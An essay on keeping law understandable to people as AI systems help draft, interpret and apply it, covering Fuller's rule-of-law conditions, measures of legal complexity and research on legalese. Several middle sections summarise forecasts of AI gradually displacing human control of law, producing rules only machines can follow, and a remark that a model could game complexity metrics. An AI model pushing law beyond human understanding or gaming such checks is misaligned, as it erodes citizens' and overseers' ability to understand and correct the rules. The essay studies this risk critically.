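# Keeping law legible to humans when AI systems draft and apply it

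## What it means for law to be legible, and why AI raises the question

The legibility of law is the degree to which people can find a legal rule, understand it and predict how officials will apply it to them. Philosophers have long treated something close to legibility as part of the rule of law, the ideal that rulers as well as ruled should act under settled public rules. The subject has become more urgent because legislatures, agencies and courts have begun to use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to help draft bills, read statutes and prepare decisions in individual cases. If these systems come to do most of this work, the law could become easier to follow, or it could grow beyond what the people who enact it, live under it and oversee it can understand.

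### A tax deadline

Suppose a self-employed carpenter has to file a tax return. She has to know that there is a deadline and find where the tax office posts it. She also has to understand the rule, including whether the date applies to people who started trading halfway through the year and whether the exception for a "reasonable excuse" covers a week in hospital. She then relies on the rule by filing on the last day and planning her month on the assumption that the office will treat the return as on time. But if the office's software counts a return as late unless it clears a processing queue by noon, she can find and understand the published rule and still pay the penalty, because the operative rule, the one that decides her case, is different.

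Plain wording does not guarantee that people can predict a rule's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, substantially revised June 2026) contrasts a numerical speed limit with a norm requiring people to drive at a "reasonable" speed. Any driver can read the second rule, but few could predict how a police officer or a court will interpret it.

Publication alone doesn't make a law legible either. The encyclopedia entry describes public law as law that is formally announced and that people can find and understand. It also says that laws tell citizens what to do and tell officials what to do when citizens don't comply. A secret rule can still work well as an instruction to officials. The entry concedes that much modern law is technical and that ordinary people often need advice, so the realistic demand may be that at least professionals can reliably work out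 what the law requires. If the carpenter learns her deadline from an accountant, the law is still legible to her in this weaker sense, but it no longer is if the accountant can't work out the deadline.

Transparency about how a text was written is separate from its legibility. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) recounts two cases from 2023: a Massachusetts bill with a section disclosing that ChatGPT had helped to draft it, and an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, whose sponsor hid ChatGPT's authorship until the council had adopted it. The Massachusetts disclosure helps readers decide how carefully to check the bill, but it doesn't help them understand it. Similarly, the Brazilian sponsor concealed how the ordinance was written, however clear the ordinance may be.

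People also confuse legibility with the explainability of an AI model, which is how far anyone can work out why the model produced a given output. To plan, the carpenter needs the tax software's decisions to match the published deadline, but she doesn't need to know how the software works. Even a perfect account of its calculations, delivered after the penalty, would not have helped her plan. She can fairly ask afterwards for an explanation of how the rule applied to her. *Rule of Law: A Basic Account* treats this as part of publicity, under which officials must explain on reasonable demand how they applied a rule in an individual case and must let the person argue back. Legibility and explainability are therefore related, because an official who can't explain the model will struggle to meet that duty.

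### Fuller's eight conditions

Most discussions of what law needs in order to guide people go back to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969), Fuller describes an inept king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists in order. Each failure implies a condition that law must meet. Rules must be general, public, prospective rather than retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must act consistently with the rules they have declared.

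Five of these bear directly on legibility.

- **Publicity.** Fuller's demand is modest: the ruler must at least make the rules available to the people who have to observe them.
- **Clarity.** A rule that its subjects can't understand fails even if everyone has a copy. Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians had made this complaint against English common law, whose sources seemed to them so obscure that judges were making much of it up as they went along.
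- **Stability.** The failure is change so frequent that people cannot orient their conduct by the rules. How frequent is too frequent depends on who is reading. The carpenter can cope with a new deadline each year and would give up if it moved every week; a computer could take either.
- **The possibility of compliance.** A ruler fails to make law by demanding conduct beyond the powers of the people addressed, however clearly the demand reads.
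- **Agreement between the declared rule and official action.** The noon cut-off in the carpenter's case breaks this condition. In the revised edition Fuller gives it about ten pages, against two for clarity.

Fuller's last condition also applies where there is no explicit rule. In a passage from the revised edition that DBx (2021) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Fuller held that a government must then respect "the justified expectations" that its own conduct has created. If the tax office has accepted returns filed at 11 p.m. for a decade and then stops without notice, the carpenter has a grievance, even if no regulation ever covered the filing hour.

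Philosophers have debated the status of these conditions for sixty years. Fuller thought that a system that disregarded them badly enough would not count as law. Joseph Raz replied that they are like a knife's sharpness, which makes it work well for good or bad ends. Both sides accept that people can't plan around rules they can't know, so the dispute has limited bearing on legibility. A more practical objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that checklists built for rule-based government are an inadequate basis for judging algorithms in public administration. That warning seems fair, because Fuller's list names ways law can fail its readers but doesn't set a threshold for any of them or identify which readers count.

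### The stages at which law can become illegible

Different people need to understand a law at different points in its life, and a text can lose them at any of those points.

| Stage | How legibility fails | Who needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The text grows too long or tangled for its drafters to keep in view, or departs from the policy they set out to write | Legislative counsel (the professional lawyers who turn policy instructions into bill text) and the bill's sponsors |
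| Review and vote | Members vote on provisions whose effects they cannot trace | Legislators, their staff, journalists and the groups the bill would affect |
| Interpretation | A court or agency reaches a meaning by reasoning that readers cannot follow or could not have foreseen | Judges, agency lawyers, advocates and the parties |
| Application | The operative rule drifts away from the published text | Front-line officials, the person affected and whoever hears the appeal |

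Interpretation here means statutory interpretation, which is deciding what an enacted text means and how it applies to a case. Problems at one stage tend to cause problems at later ones. For example, a legislator who never understood the deadline provision cannot tell, two years later, that the tax office is applying it wrongly.

AI researchers have a version of this problem with the output of their own systems. They use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise work they could not fully check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. For example, a legislator's aide might try a simple form of scalable oversight by asking one AI model to look for hidden exceptions in a bill that another drafted.

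### How AI could put law out of reach

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would gradually stop needing them. The paper holds that states serve their citizens partly because they can't function without people to pay taxes, fill the army and police, and, as officials, use judgement when they apply the letter of the law. It expects this dependence to weaken in several areas, including law.

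The argument begins with a government's reasons for handing work to AI systems. States compete, and one that keeps people in charge of defence, planning and regulation may fall behind one that doesn't. AI systems could also analyse information around the clock and implement new regulations almost at once, probably at a lower long-run cost than human administrators. A government intent on control has another reason, because AI officials would not build their own power bases or defy it out of personal conviction, as long as it does control them.

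Once AI systems are adopted, politicians still hold office and vote, but they look to the systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". The last dependence is the most serious, because legislators can independently check a draft written with AI help against existing law only if they can find out what that law says without asking a model. Kulveit and colleagues add that human review of AI decisions, where it happens at all, may depend on yet more AI, so scalable oversight could deepen the reliance it was supposed to limit.

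In the extreme scenario, AI systems dominate the drafting and interpretation of law and produce rules that suit machines better than people. Citizens cannot understand or navigate these rules without AI help, so they can no longer take part in the legal system as autonomous agents.

Most people already need help to navigate the law, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the need for lawyers makes some mediation unavoidable. But when the carpenter asks an accountant, the mediator is a person who understands the rule, can object to it in public and can testify about it to a committee. If only AI systems can describe the law reliably, it fails even the encyclopedia's relaxed standard, under which law need only be legible to professionals.

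The step from AI-drafted law to machine-suited law is the weakest in the argument. Language models can read ordinary prose, so they don't need statutes that people can't read. Law is more likely to become machine-suited because people choose to make it so, and some writers already advocate this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes moving legal systems to machine speed and publishing more law as code, so that software can check an AI agent's conduct against the law each time the agent acts. A change in the law would then change the conduct required of every agent under it. That would suit the agents, but people need time to hear about a new rule, which is why Fuller asked for stability. The proposal covers only provisions that drafters can express as rules, and the carpenter's deadline would be among the first converted to code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for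 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also argues for executable law, accepts that much of law may never convert to code and that terms such as "good faith" are vague on purpose. It treats tax and financial regulation as convertible, but not constitutional interpretation.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses Fuller's conditions to raise similar worries. Kolt considers what would happen if AI agents that can generally outperform people at cognitive tasks wrote, interpreted and enforced law. Law would become less stable if these agents produced rules faster than anyone could learn them, and less intelligible if they reasoned in ways that people couldn't follow. Kolt imagines judicial opinions written in languages that only AI systems can decipher. Compliance might become impossible in practice, because a lawmaker with superhuman abilities could set a standard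 of care to match those abilities, requiring people to monitor and guard against more risks than they could track. If rules adapted continuously in real time, they would no longer be general or public, and Kolt holds that such rules would be arbitrary power rather than law.

Kolt suggests in a footnote that AI agents might instead make laws more consistent, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law. This possibility deserves more than a footnote. Freedom from contradiction is one of Fuller's eight conditions, and human legislatures struggle to achieve it because they add to a large body of statute piece by piece. A system that could compare every new clause with every old one might do much better. But consistency doesn't guarantee clarity. A tax code without contradictions could still be incomprehensible to both the carpenter and her accountant.

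Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. AI agents that caught every infraction would make official action match the declared rule more closely than any human police force has. But Kolt expects "perfect enforcement" to do more harm than good, partly because it could stifle civil disobedience and punish people who challenge a law before their challenge is heard. Much existing law developed on the assumption that officials would enforce it only in part, and people have learned to predict that partial enforcement.

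### What has happened and what remains a forecast

Kolt acknowledges that the article mixes description with speculation. The descriptive part covers the use of AI in legal work. A city council has enacted a text that a chatbot wrote, governments have signalled plans to go further, and some US federal judges have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. Kolt also cites online communities of AI agents whose rules already adapt in real time, but that is very different from a government adapting its citizens' laws this way.

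Both works forecast damage to legibility, but neither reports a statute that people could no longer understand because an AI system wrote it, or a legislature that no longer understood its own law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues write about the legal system almost entirely in terms of what could or might happen, and they present rules suited to machines as part of a more extreme scenario than the one in which politicians rely on AI for advice. The two works are also not independent evidence, since Kolt quotes *Gradual Disempowerment* for the claim that law may become incomprehensible. Together they offer a plausible mechanism and early signs of its first stage.

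Kulveit and colleagues propose that AI systems or their outputs should have to meet high standards of human understandability. To tell whether the later stages are arriving, they also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, among other indicators, as a proxy for how well people can comprehend it. That would require a workable measure of legal complexity, covering the size, internal cross-referencing, number of conditions and exceptions, and linguistic difficulty of a body of law. It would also require a record of how complex the law had become before AI systems were involved.

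## How legal complexity is measured and how fast it has grown

No standard measure of legal complexity exists. Most Americans think the federal tax code is too complex, and Ruhl and Katz (2015), in *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, asked how anyone could prove it. A critic would need a definition of complexity, a way to measure it, and a standard for how complex the code should be. Ruhl and Katz found no accepted set of measures and no agreed standard.

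The cost of compliance is one possible measure of legal complexity, but it depends on how conscientious taxpayers are as well as on the law. Americans spent 6.1 billion hours and $168 billion complying with the tax code in 2012. People and businesses in Greece reportedly spend little on tax compliance, but that doesn't mean Greek tax law is simple. Researchers have mostly measured the text of the law instead, and their measures fall into six families.

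### Length

Length is the easiest property to count, in pages, words or tokens (chunks of text between spaces, roughly equivalent to words). *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (2024), Georg and Colliard's presentation of their research on bank rules, counts 30 pages in the first Basel accord on bank capital (1988), 347 in the second (2004) and 616 in the third (2011–2014).

Even a simple count of the law's length is open to argument. *Is the Tax Code the longest Title?* (Bommarito, 2013) answers that it depends, and compares the titles, or subject divisions, of the US Code (the official compilation of federal statutes) by several counts.

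Length doesn't show how much of the text a particular reader needs. If Congress doubled the tax code by adding rules for oil companies, a carpenter would be no worse off, provided she could still find her filing deadline. Length also doesn't show how much meaning each word carries. An earlier draft of *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2020) warns that a regulation may be shorter because it uses more abstract concepts. A drafter can replace a page of listed receipts with the word "income", but the reader then has to find out what counts as income.

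### Depth of structure

*A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) represents each title of the US Code as a tree, with the title at the root and its subdivisions, from chapters and sections down to numbered items, as branches. A unit's depth is its number of steps from the root, and a level's breadth is the number of units at that depth. In 1994 the units of Title 3, on the President, were on average 3.14 steps from the root, and the deepest were six steps away. Between 1994 and 2023 most titles grew mainly in breadth, although many titles on economic and social matters also grew deeper.

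Ruhl and Katz acknowledge that greater depth can make a law harder or easier to read. A six-part test is usually easier to follow as six numbered items than as one long paragraph, even though numbering adds depth. But a reader may never reach an exception four levels down in a different subsection.

### Cross-references

A provision that depends on another usually cites it. Researchers can therefore treat a body of law as a network, with sections as points and citations as arrows between them. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) use this model in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* because it resembles how lawyers work. Lawyers read a section, look at its neighbours and perhaps follow a reference elsewhere. The arrows leaving a section show what its reader may have to look up, and those arriving show how many other sections rely on it.

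Some references burden readers more than others, but a raw count treats them all equally. In the US federal law analysed in *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021), 2,719 sections cite a single provision on public access to agency records, which a lawyer only has to learn once. New references tend to accumulate on sections that are already prominent, so Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references. In Germany, however, heavily cited sections increasingly cite other sections, and these chains of references may make the law harder to navigate.

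The same technique works within a single bill. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) mapped a bill's definitions as a network and searched it for loops, in which one term's definition relies on a second term whose definition leads back to the first.

### Variety of vocabulary

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how evenly a text draws on its vocabulary. If a text has V different words and word k makes up a share pₖ of the total, its entropy is

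S = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Dividing S by log₂ V gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes texts with vocabularies of different sizes comparable. Suppose a text has only four different words. If each makes up a quarter of the text, S is 2 and normalised entropy is 1. If the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, S falls to 1.75 and normalised entropy to 0.875.

Jeong and colleagues found that the normalised entropy of the US Code fell over the decades while its word count rose. They interpret the fall as a sign of standardisation. That may have helped readers, because when drafters repeat one defined term, nobody has to wonder whether a synonym means something else.

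But a narrow vocabulary can still be difficult. Hashimoto, Brown and Marshall (2025), in *Lexical Complexity in US Statutes*, compared the US Code with news articles, academic articles and film and television subtitles. The Code had the least varied vocabulary but used more rare, abstract and technical words. Entropy also ignores word order, so shuffling every word in the tax code would not change its entropy.

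### Conditions and exceptions

Each condition adds to the number of situations a reader has to consider. Three independent yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and ten allow 1,024.

A simple way to estimate this burden is to count phrases such as "subject to" and "notwithstanding". Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, did so for 1,660 documents in the Greek government gazette's series for primary legislation, dating from 2019 to 2025. Their complexity score is

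C = 3 + 0.6h + 0.04r

where h is the number of such phrases and r the number of references to other statutes, with a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 10. A law with five of these phrases and 50 references scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. One phrase therefore weighs as much as 15 references. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say plainly that they chose these weights to spread out the scores and have not validated them. The formula also makes no allowance for length, so any law with twelve such phrases gets the maximum score, whether it runs to three pages or 300.

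The 2023 version of Colliard and Georg's *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* borrows a more careful method from software engineering. It treats a regulation as an algorithm that takes in facts about a bank and returns a regulatory action. Colliard and Georg then count operators, such as "if" and "plus", and operands, the quantities and things the operators act on. They aim to separate "problem complexity", the number of different rules a regulation imposes however it is worded, from the difficulty of its language. When they wrote the risk weights of the first Basel accord as computer code, the measures of problem complexity were very close to those for the original text.

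These counts work poorly for vague conditions. "Reasonable excuse" counts as a single condition, however many situations it might cover.

### Readability scores

Readability formulas estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid formula expresses the result as a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A sentence in the usual statutory style might read, "A penalty is payable by any taxpayer who fails to deliver a return on or before the filing date, unless the taxpayer establishes a reasonable excuse for the failure." It has 29 words and 52 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 11.31 + 21.16 − 15.59, or 16.9, which is beyond the end of a four-year university degree.

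A plainer version might read: "You must file your return by the deadline. If you file late, you must pay a penalty. You do not have to pay it if you can show a reasonable excuse." This has 31 words, 39 syllables and three sentences, so its grade is 4.03 + 14.85 − 15.59, or 3.3.

The rewrite is better for the carpenter, but deleting its last sentence would lower the grade further, to 2.3, and take away her defence.

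A short provision in everyday words can also be impossible to understand alone. The invented rule "Section 12 does not apply if section 9 or section 31 applies" has a reading grade level of 7.8, so a young teenager could read it aloud, but nobody could say what it means without looking up the three sections it cites.

Katz and colleagues reproduce two provisions from an official translation of the German Civil Code. Section 2 reads "Majority begins at the age of eighteen" and can be understood on its own. Section 40 is only two sentences long. It allows an association's articles to override certain default rules but identifies those rules only by number, so readers have to consult seven other sections to learn which rules the association may change, and an eighth to learn which one it may not.

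### A quarter-century of growth

Katz and colleagues took yearly snapshots of the US Code and of German federal statutes from 1994 to 2018. They turned each snapshot into a network of structural units, such as chapters, sections and paragraphs, and counted the words, units and cross-references. Coupette and colleagues extended the work to regulations, the rules that executive agencies make under authority from the legislature, for 1998 to 2019. The table's figures for statutes come from the first study and those for regulations from the second.

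| Federal law | Period | Words (tokens) | Structural units | Cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 1994–2018 | 14.0m to 21.2m (+51%) | 452,400 to 828,100 (+83%) | 58,000 to 88,600 (+53%) |
| German statutes | 1994–2018 | 4.5m to 7.4m (+64%) | 120,600 to 161,400 (+34%) | 76,900 to 139,100 (+81%) |
| US regulations | 1998–2019 | 43.9m to 84.3m (+92%) | 1.4m to 2.7m (+91%) | 134,600 to 348,400 (+159%) |
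| German regulations | 1998–2019 | 3.9m to 5.4m (+39%) | 87,900 to 113,700 (+29%) | 33,500 to 47,100 (+41%) |

The text of the statutes grew by about 1.7% a year in the United States and 2.1% in Germany. American drafters mainly added subdivisions, while German drafters mainly added cross-references. US statutes had about four references per thousand words at both the start and end of the period, which suggests that they hardly became more interconnected relative to their length. The German figure rose from about 17 to 19.

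Between 1998 and 2019, statutes grew faster in Germany (54%) than in the United States (41%). With regulations included, however, US federal law grew faster, by 79% compared with 47% for German federal law. Regulations made up about four-fifths of the US total by 2019, so tracking only Acts of Congress would miss most of the growth.

Katz and colleagues also examined which subjects had grown. Official headings were of little help, because Title 42, "The Public Health and Welfare", also contains chapters on energy policy and space activities. So they used an algorithm to group chapters and laws that cite one another heavily. They ran it 1,000 times for each year, kept only the groupings that appeared in at least 95% of the runs, and followed the groups over time. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and tax, environmental protection and immigration also grew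 strongly. Katz and colleagues conclude that the law grew mainly because the welfare state expanded, backed by an expanding tax state.

"Driver" is a strong word for this evidence, because the study shows where text accumulated but doesn't test why legislators added it. The 20 largest groups also account for only about half of the US growth, compared with about 80% in Germany. Legislatures can reverse the trend. Every German count fell between 2005 and 2006, probably because parliament passed eight statutes to clear out old law.

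Katz and Michael Bommarito had earlier ranked the titles of the US Code in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2013), which combined structure, language and interdependence to estimate how hard it would be for someone to acquire the knowledge in each title. Title 42 came first by a substantial margin and tax law came second, according to Outterson's *Health care statutes are the most complex in the US*. The data were from 2010, before the Affordable Care Act was added to Title 42. The ranking is relative, so it can't show whether even the top title is too complex.

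### Measurements since language models spread

Most of this record predates language models. The data from Jeong and colleagues end in 2023, too early to show much effect from ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. The Greek data run to 2025 and include 24,360 citations among 3,964 laws, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis don't separate laws drafted with AI from the rest.

In Britain and Sweden, almost one in ten parliamentary motions contained some AI-assisted text in 2025–26, up from close to zero in 2021–22, according to Chalmers' *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the two most recent Congresses through an AI detector. The detector classed a quarter of the documents in the Record from the latest three months as AI-generated. Decker found no effect of AI use on the policy content of substantive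 bills or the number of bills members proposed, but does not report on the bills' length or complexity.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether bills have become longer or more complex since language models spread. Such a test is worth running because Decker found that AI-written speeches are wordier, and the same set of bills could support it. A researcher could compare AI-assisted bills with other bills from the same office on the same subject. Showing only that statutes are longer than in 2022 would prove little, because they were already growing by about 2% a year. Bills as introduced would also be a better source than the US Code, which can lag several years behind the law in force.

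### Complexity as an indicator of comprehension

The proposal to track the complexity of legislation as a proxy for human comprehension assumes that complexity measures predict whether people understand the law. Colliard and Georg tested this assumption, which few others have done. They gave participants a bank's balance sheet and randomly generated rules modelled on the first Basel accord, and asked them to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets. They checked whether each measure predicted wrong answers, and the time taken to reach right ones, better than length alone. Only two of the five measures did, both of them measures of problem complexity. This result favours counts of distinct rules over the other measures. However, calculating a bank's assets is a narrow task, and the results may not carry over to someone reading housing or family law.

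Ruhl and Katz object that readability and compliance costs are consequences of complexity, so measuring them is like taking a patient's temperature, which shows how ill the patient is but not why. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to simplify a statute, but it matters less for an early-warning indicator, whose purpose is to detect that something is wrong.

A more serious problem is that most of the measures describe the whole body of law, while people need answers to particular questions. A better indicator would start from a fixed set of questions, such as when a carpenter who started trading in July must file, and count the words, sections and conditions a reader must get through to answer each one. It would include regulations and report each count separately, because a single score hides trade-offs such as that between subdivisions and cross-references. It would also have to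 use the same counting method for the years before and after drafters began to use AI. Even then, it would miss changes in how officials apply the law, such as the noon cut-off in the carpenter's case.

Any measure with consequences attached would also give drafters a reason to game it, and they would have several ways to do so.

- **Length.** Drafters can shorten a statute by leaving the detail to ministers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis checked ministers' promises against three much-debated Greek laws and found that the most common outcome was deferral to a later ministerial decision.
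- **Cross-references.** Drafters can cite an Act by its popular name instead of by section number. Coupette and colleagues' method doesn't count references of that kind, although the reader still has to look them up.
- **Conditions.** Drafters can replace "notwithstanding" with a phrase that isn't on the list.
- **Readability.** Drafters can break up sentences, or delete an exception that protects people.

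A language model could make all of these changes in seconds if someone told it to lower the score. A yearly test of accountants, caseworkers and self-employed people on a random sample of provisions would be harder to game, because drafters wouldn't know the questions in advance and would have to write rules that those readers could understand.

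## Why people, including lawyers, find legal text hard to understand

Since 2021 the cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson have tested how well people understand and remember legal text, and whether rewriting it helps. They tested readers on contracts, and have also analysed the US Code and asked members of the public to write laws. They trace much of the difficulty to sentences that put one clause in the middle of another, which lawyers also find hard to follow.

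### A clause inside a clause

Legal drafters have a habit of centre-embedding, which means placing one clause in the middle of another. An invented tax provision might read: "A return that a taxpayer (including a taxpayer who began to trade during the tax year, unless section 12 applies) delivers after the filing date is subject to a penalty."

The main clause is only "a return is subject to a penalty", but 23 words separate "return" from "is". Fifteen of those words also separate "taxpayer" from "delivers". The reader has to keep two unfinished clauses in mind while taking in a third.

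A plainer version would be: "If a taxpayer delivers a return after the filing date, the return is subject to a penalty. This rule also covers a taxpayer who began to trade during the tax year, unless section 12 applies." This is five words longer, so it would score as slightly more complex by word count, but it is easier to read because the reader can finish one thought before starting the next.

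Both versions contain the same law, with a deadline, a penalty, a rule for people who started trading partway through the year, and an exception that depends on another section. A carpenter who started in July has to find section 12 whichever version she reads.

Real rules also have clauses that interrupt the main sentence. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reproduces a US federal aviation rule that identifies unsafe products "and, as appropriate, prescribes inspections". The drafter put a clause about what the Administrator has found between the verbs "identifies" and "prescribes". Splitting the sentence in two would remove the interruption, but readers still wouldn't know when an inspection is "appropriate", because the original sentence doesn't define the word.

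### What ordinary readers remember

An early experiment, *What did I sign?* (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues, 2021), found that people recalled and understood less of a contract in legal style than of a plain-English version. Placing one clause in the middle of another (centre-embedding) hurt recall more than using the passive voice did.

The larger study, *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), first compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, using about 10 million words of text. More than 70% of the contract sentences had an embedded clause, compared with about 30% in academic texts (Klement, 2022). The contracts also used the passive voice about four times as often as other texts (Dinerstein, *Understanding Lawyers*).

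The study then tested 184 people in two experiments. According to Dinerstein, participants read six short passages on ordinary contract matters such as warranties and settling disputes, three in legalese and three in plain English. One passage, which Klement reprints, covers a grocer's purchase of 10,000 units of chocolate milk. The legalese version puts a temperature limit in capital letters in the middle of the delivery promise, while the plain version gives the limit its own sentence.

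*Even lawyers don't like legalese*, from MIT News, reports that nonlawyers typically recalled about 38% of a passage in legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain version. Removing the embedded clauses helped most. Replacing uncommon words, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped, but MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that passive verbs and unusual capitalization made no difference to comprehension.

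The researchers also estimated how much each participant read by asking them to pick out real authors from a list of names. People with more reading experience understood more. But in the 2021 experiment, the researchers found no sign that legalese hindered experienced readers any less than inexperienced ones.

### How lawyers did on the same test

*Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023) gave similar tasks to 105 US lawyers. According to Big Think, they read from twelve pairs of contract excerpts, with one excerpt in each pair written in legalese and the other in plain English. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain text. Nonlawyers reading plain English therefore did about as well on this task as lawyers reading legalese.

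These results don't fully support the title of the 2022 paper. The experiments changed the wording and kept the content the same, so they can show that wording matters but can't rule out that specialised concepts matter too. Lawyers also did better than nonlawyers on legalese, which suggests that legal knowledge, or at least practice at reading contracts, helps.

A second group of 102 lawyers rated excerpts in one style or the other. Cosmos' *Even lawyers hate reading "legalese"* reports that they gave the plain versions higher marks for quality, were more willing to hire whoever wrote them, and considered them equally enforceable. The researchers had started with five possible reasons for legalese:

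- lawyers no longer notice how difficult it is
- they copy from old documents
- they want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues
- they want to protect their fees
- the content is too complex for any other style

They concluded that only copying survived the two experiments.

That conclusion is too strong. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams objects that the test excerpts exaggerated the style. One used "inter se", which Adams found in only 21 of the contracts companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while more than 9,000 used "hereunder". Lawyers who disliked the exaggerated excerpts might still defend common legalese. Adams has also met plenty of staunch traditionalists, whose views don't show up in an average. And a lawyer who prefers to read plain English could still write legalese to please a senior colleague.

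### Two explanations for how the wording gets there

If lawyers don't like legalese, something other than taste must explain its embedded clauses. The researchers tested two explanations in 2024. The copy-and-edit hypothesis is that a drafter starts with a simple sentence, thinks of further conditions later, and inserts them in the middle. The "magic spell" hypothesis is that people write laws in a convoluted way to signal authority. A law changes people's rights and duties as well as describing them, much as a spell is supposed to change the world, and writers may mark such texts with unusual language. In a pilot experiment, people rhymed in 58.8% of their sentences when they wrote a spell, but in 1.8% when they recounted an event that involved one.

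In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson first confirmed that the problem extends to statutes. Using a 59-million-word collection, they found several times as many embedded clauses per sentence in the US Code as in any of six other genres, including academic writing.

They then asked 200 people to write eight short texts each about crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving. Participants wrote half the texts as lawmakers drafting a law against the crime, and half as fiction writers telling a story about someone who commits it and is punished. To imitate editing, the researchers sometimes withheld some information until the participant had finished a draft, then asked for a revision that included it.

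A story doesn't need to set out the conditions of an offence, so a second experiment, with 80 people, used a closer comparison. Participants wrote a description of the crime and its punishment as if they were tour guides warning foreign visitors. The researchers checked each sentence by hand for embedded clauses.

| Experiment | Role | Text | Sentences with an embedded clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lawmaker | Law | 48.1% |
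| First | Fiction writer | Story | 5.8% |
| Second | Lawmaker | Law | 54.6% |
| Second | Tour guide | Description of a law | 25.7% |

Those figures come from a conference version of the study. The journal version had 286 participants, all nonlawyers, and reached the same conclusions, as the University of Melbourne's *Is legal jargon actually a 'magic spell'?* explains.

The second experiment is better evidence for the magic spell hypothesis because the tour guides conveyed the same kind of content as the lawmakers. People still embedded clauses about twice as often when they wrote an official law. The tour guides also embedded clauses more than four times as often as the storytellers, although they had no authority to signal. That comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment, but it suggests that stating conditions leads writers to embed some clauses whatever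 their purpose.

Adams's simpler explanation, in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, is that participants imitated the turgid legal prose they had seen all their lives because they thought law ought to look like that. The experiments don't show whether participants were imitating or wanted to sound authoritative, since both would produce the same results.

Editing had no significant effect on how often people embedded clauses, which counts against the copy-and-edit hypothesis. But participants revised their own short drafts only once, soon after writing them. People who had no part in writing a statute can amend it over decades, often by inserting words into the middle of an existing sentence. The experiment shows that people embed clauses even without editing, but it doesn't rule out that repeated amendment adds more embedded clauses or that copying keeps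 old ones in use.

### Difficult wording and difficult substance

Some of the difficulty of a legal text comes from its wording, such as embedded clauses and rare words, and a good rewrite can remove it. The rest comes from its substance, meaning the number of conditions, exceptions and linked provisions that a reader has to combine. Removing that difficulty requires changing the law. To tell the two apart, a drafter can ask whether the simpler version would change the result of any case. If it would, the rewrite has altered the substance.

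An example from the 2022 study shows both kinds of difficulty. A contract reduces an employee's severance pay if certain payments would attract an excise tax. The sentence that says this has 47 words, and the University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* points out that 22 of them are a definition in the middle. Moving the definition to a separate sentence makes the provision easier to read. But the employee still needs the rest of the contract and some tax law to work out whether the tax applies and how much the severance pay will fall.

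In Colliard and Georg's experiment on bank rules, the number of distinct rules predicted readers' mistakes better than length did, which is evidence that substance matters. Martínez and colleagues kept the rules the same and found that wording matters too. Neither result shows whether substance or wording causes more trouble in practice. Nonlawyers still failed to recall at least half of the plain passages, but people forget ordinary prose too, and they can reread a legal text. Recalling a short passage is also much easier than combining nine provisions to work out a tax bill.

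Clearer sentences do little to reduce the amount of legal text people face. In Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, the law professor Jeremy Telman argues that the main problem with everyday online contracts is how long and how common they are. He cites a 2008 estimate that an average person would need about 30 working days a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, thinks simplifying such contracts would do nothing to protect consumers from a well-advised company.

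### Whether precision needs awkward text

Drafters can reasonably reply that precision may require awkward wording. Telman notes that courts may already have settled what an old phrase means, so a lawyer who changes it is "rolling the dice" on how a court will read the new one. Coshott (2014), in *Living in the Past*, says one of the main criticisms of plain legal language is that it is uncertain and will lead to more litigation. The worry may be greater for statutes, because when a legislature changes its wording, courts often presume that it means to change the law.

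Martínez answers that if the old language were bulletproof, nobody would have challenged it in court. This misses Telman's point, since a past challenge is how the phrase got its settled meaning. A better answer is that few words have a meaning settled in court. The University of Texas post cites a 1985 study finding that courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words in a standard real-estate purchase agreement. A drafter could replace much of the other 97% without losing any precedent.

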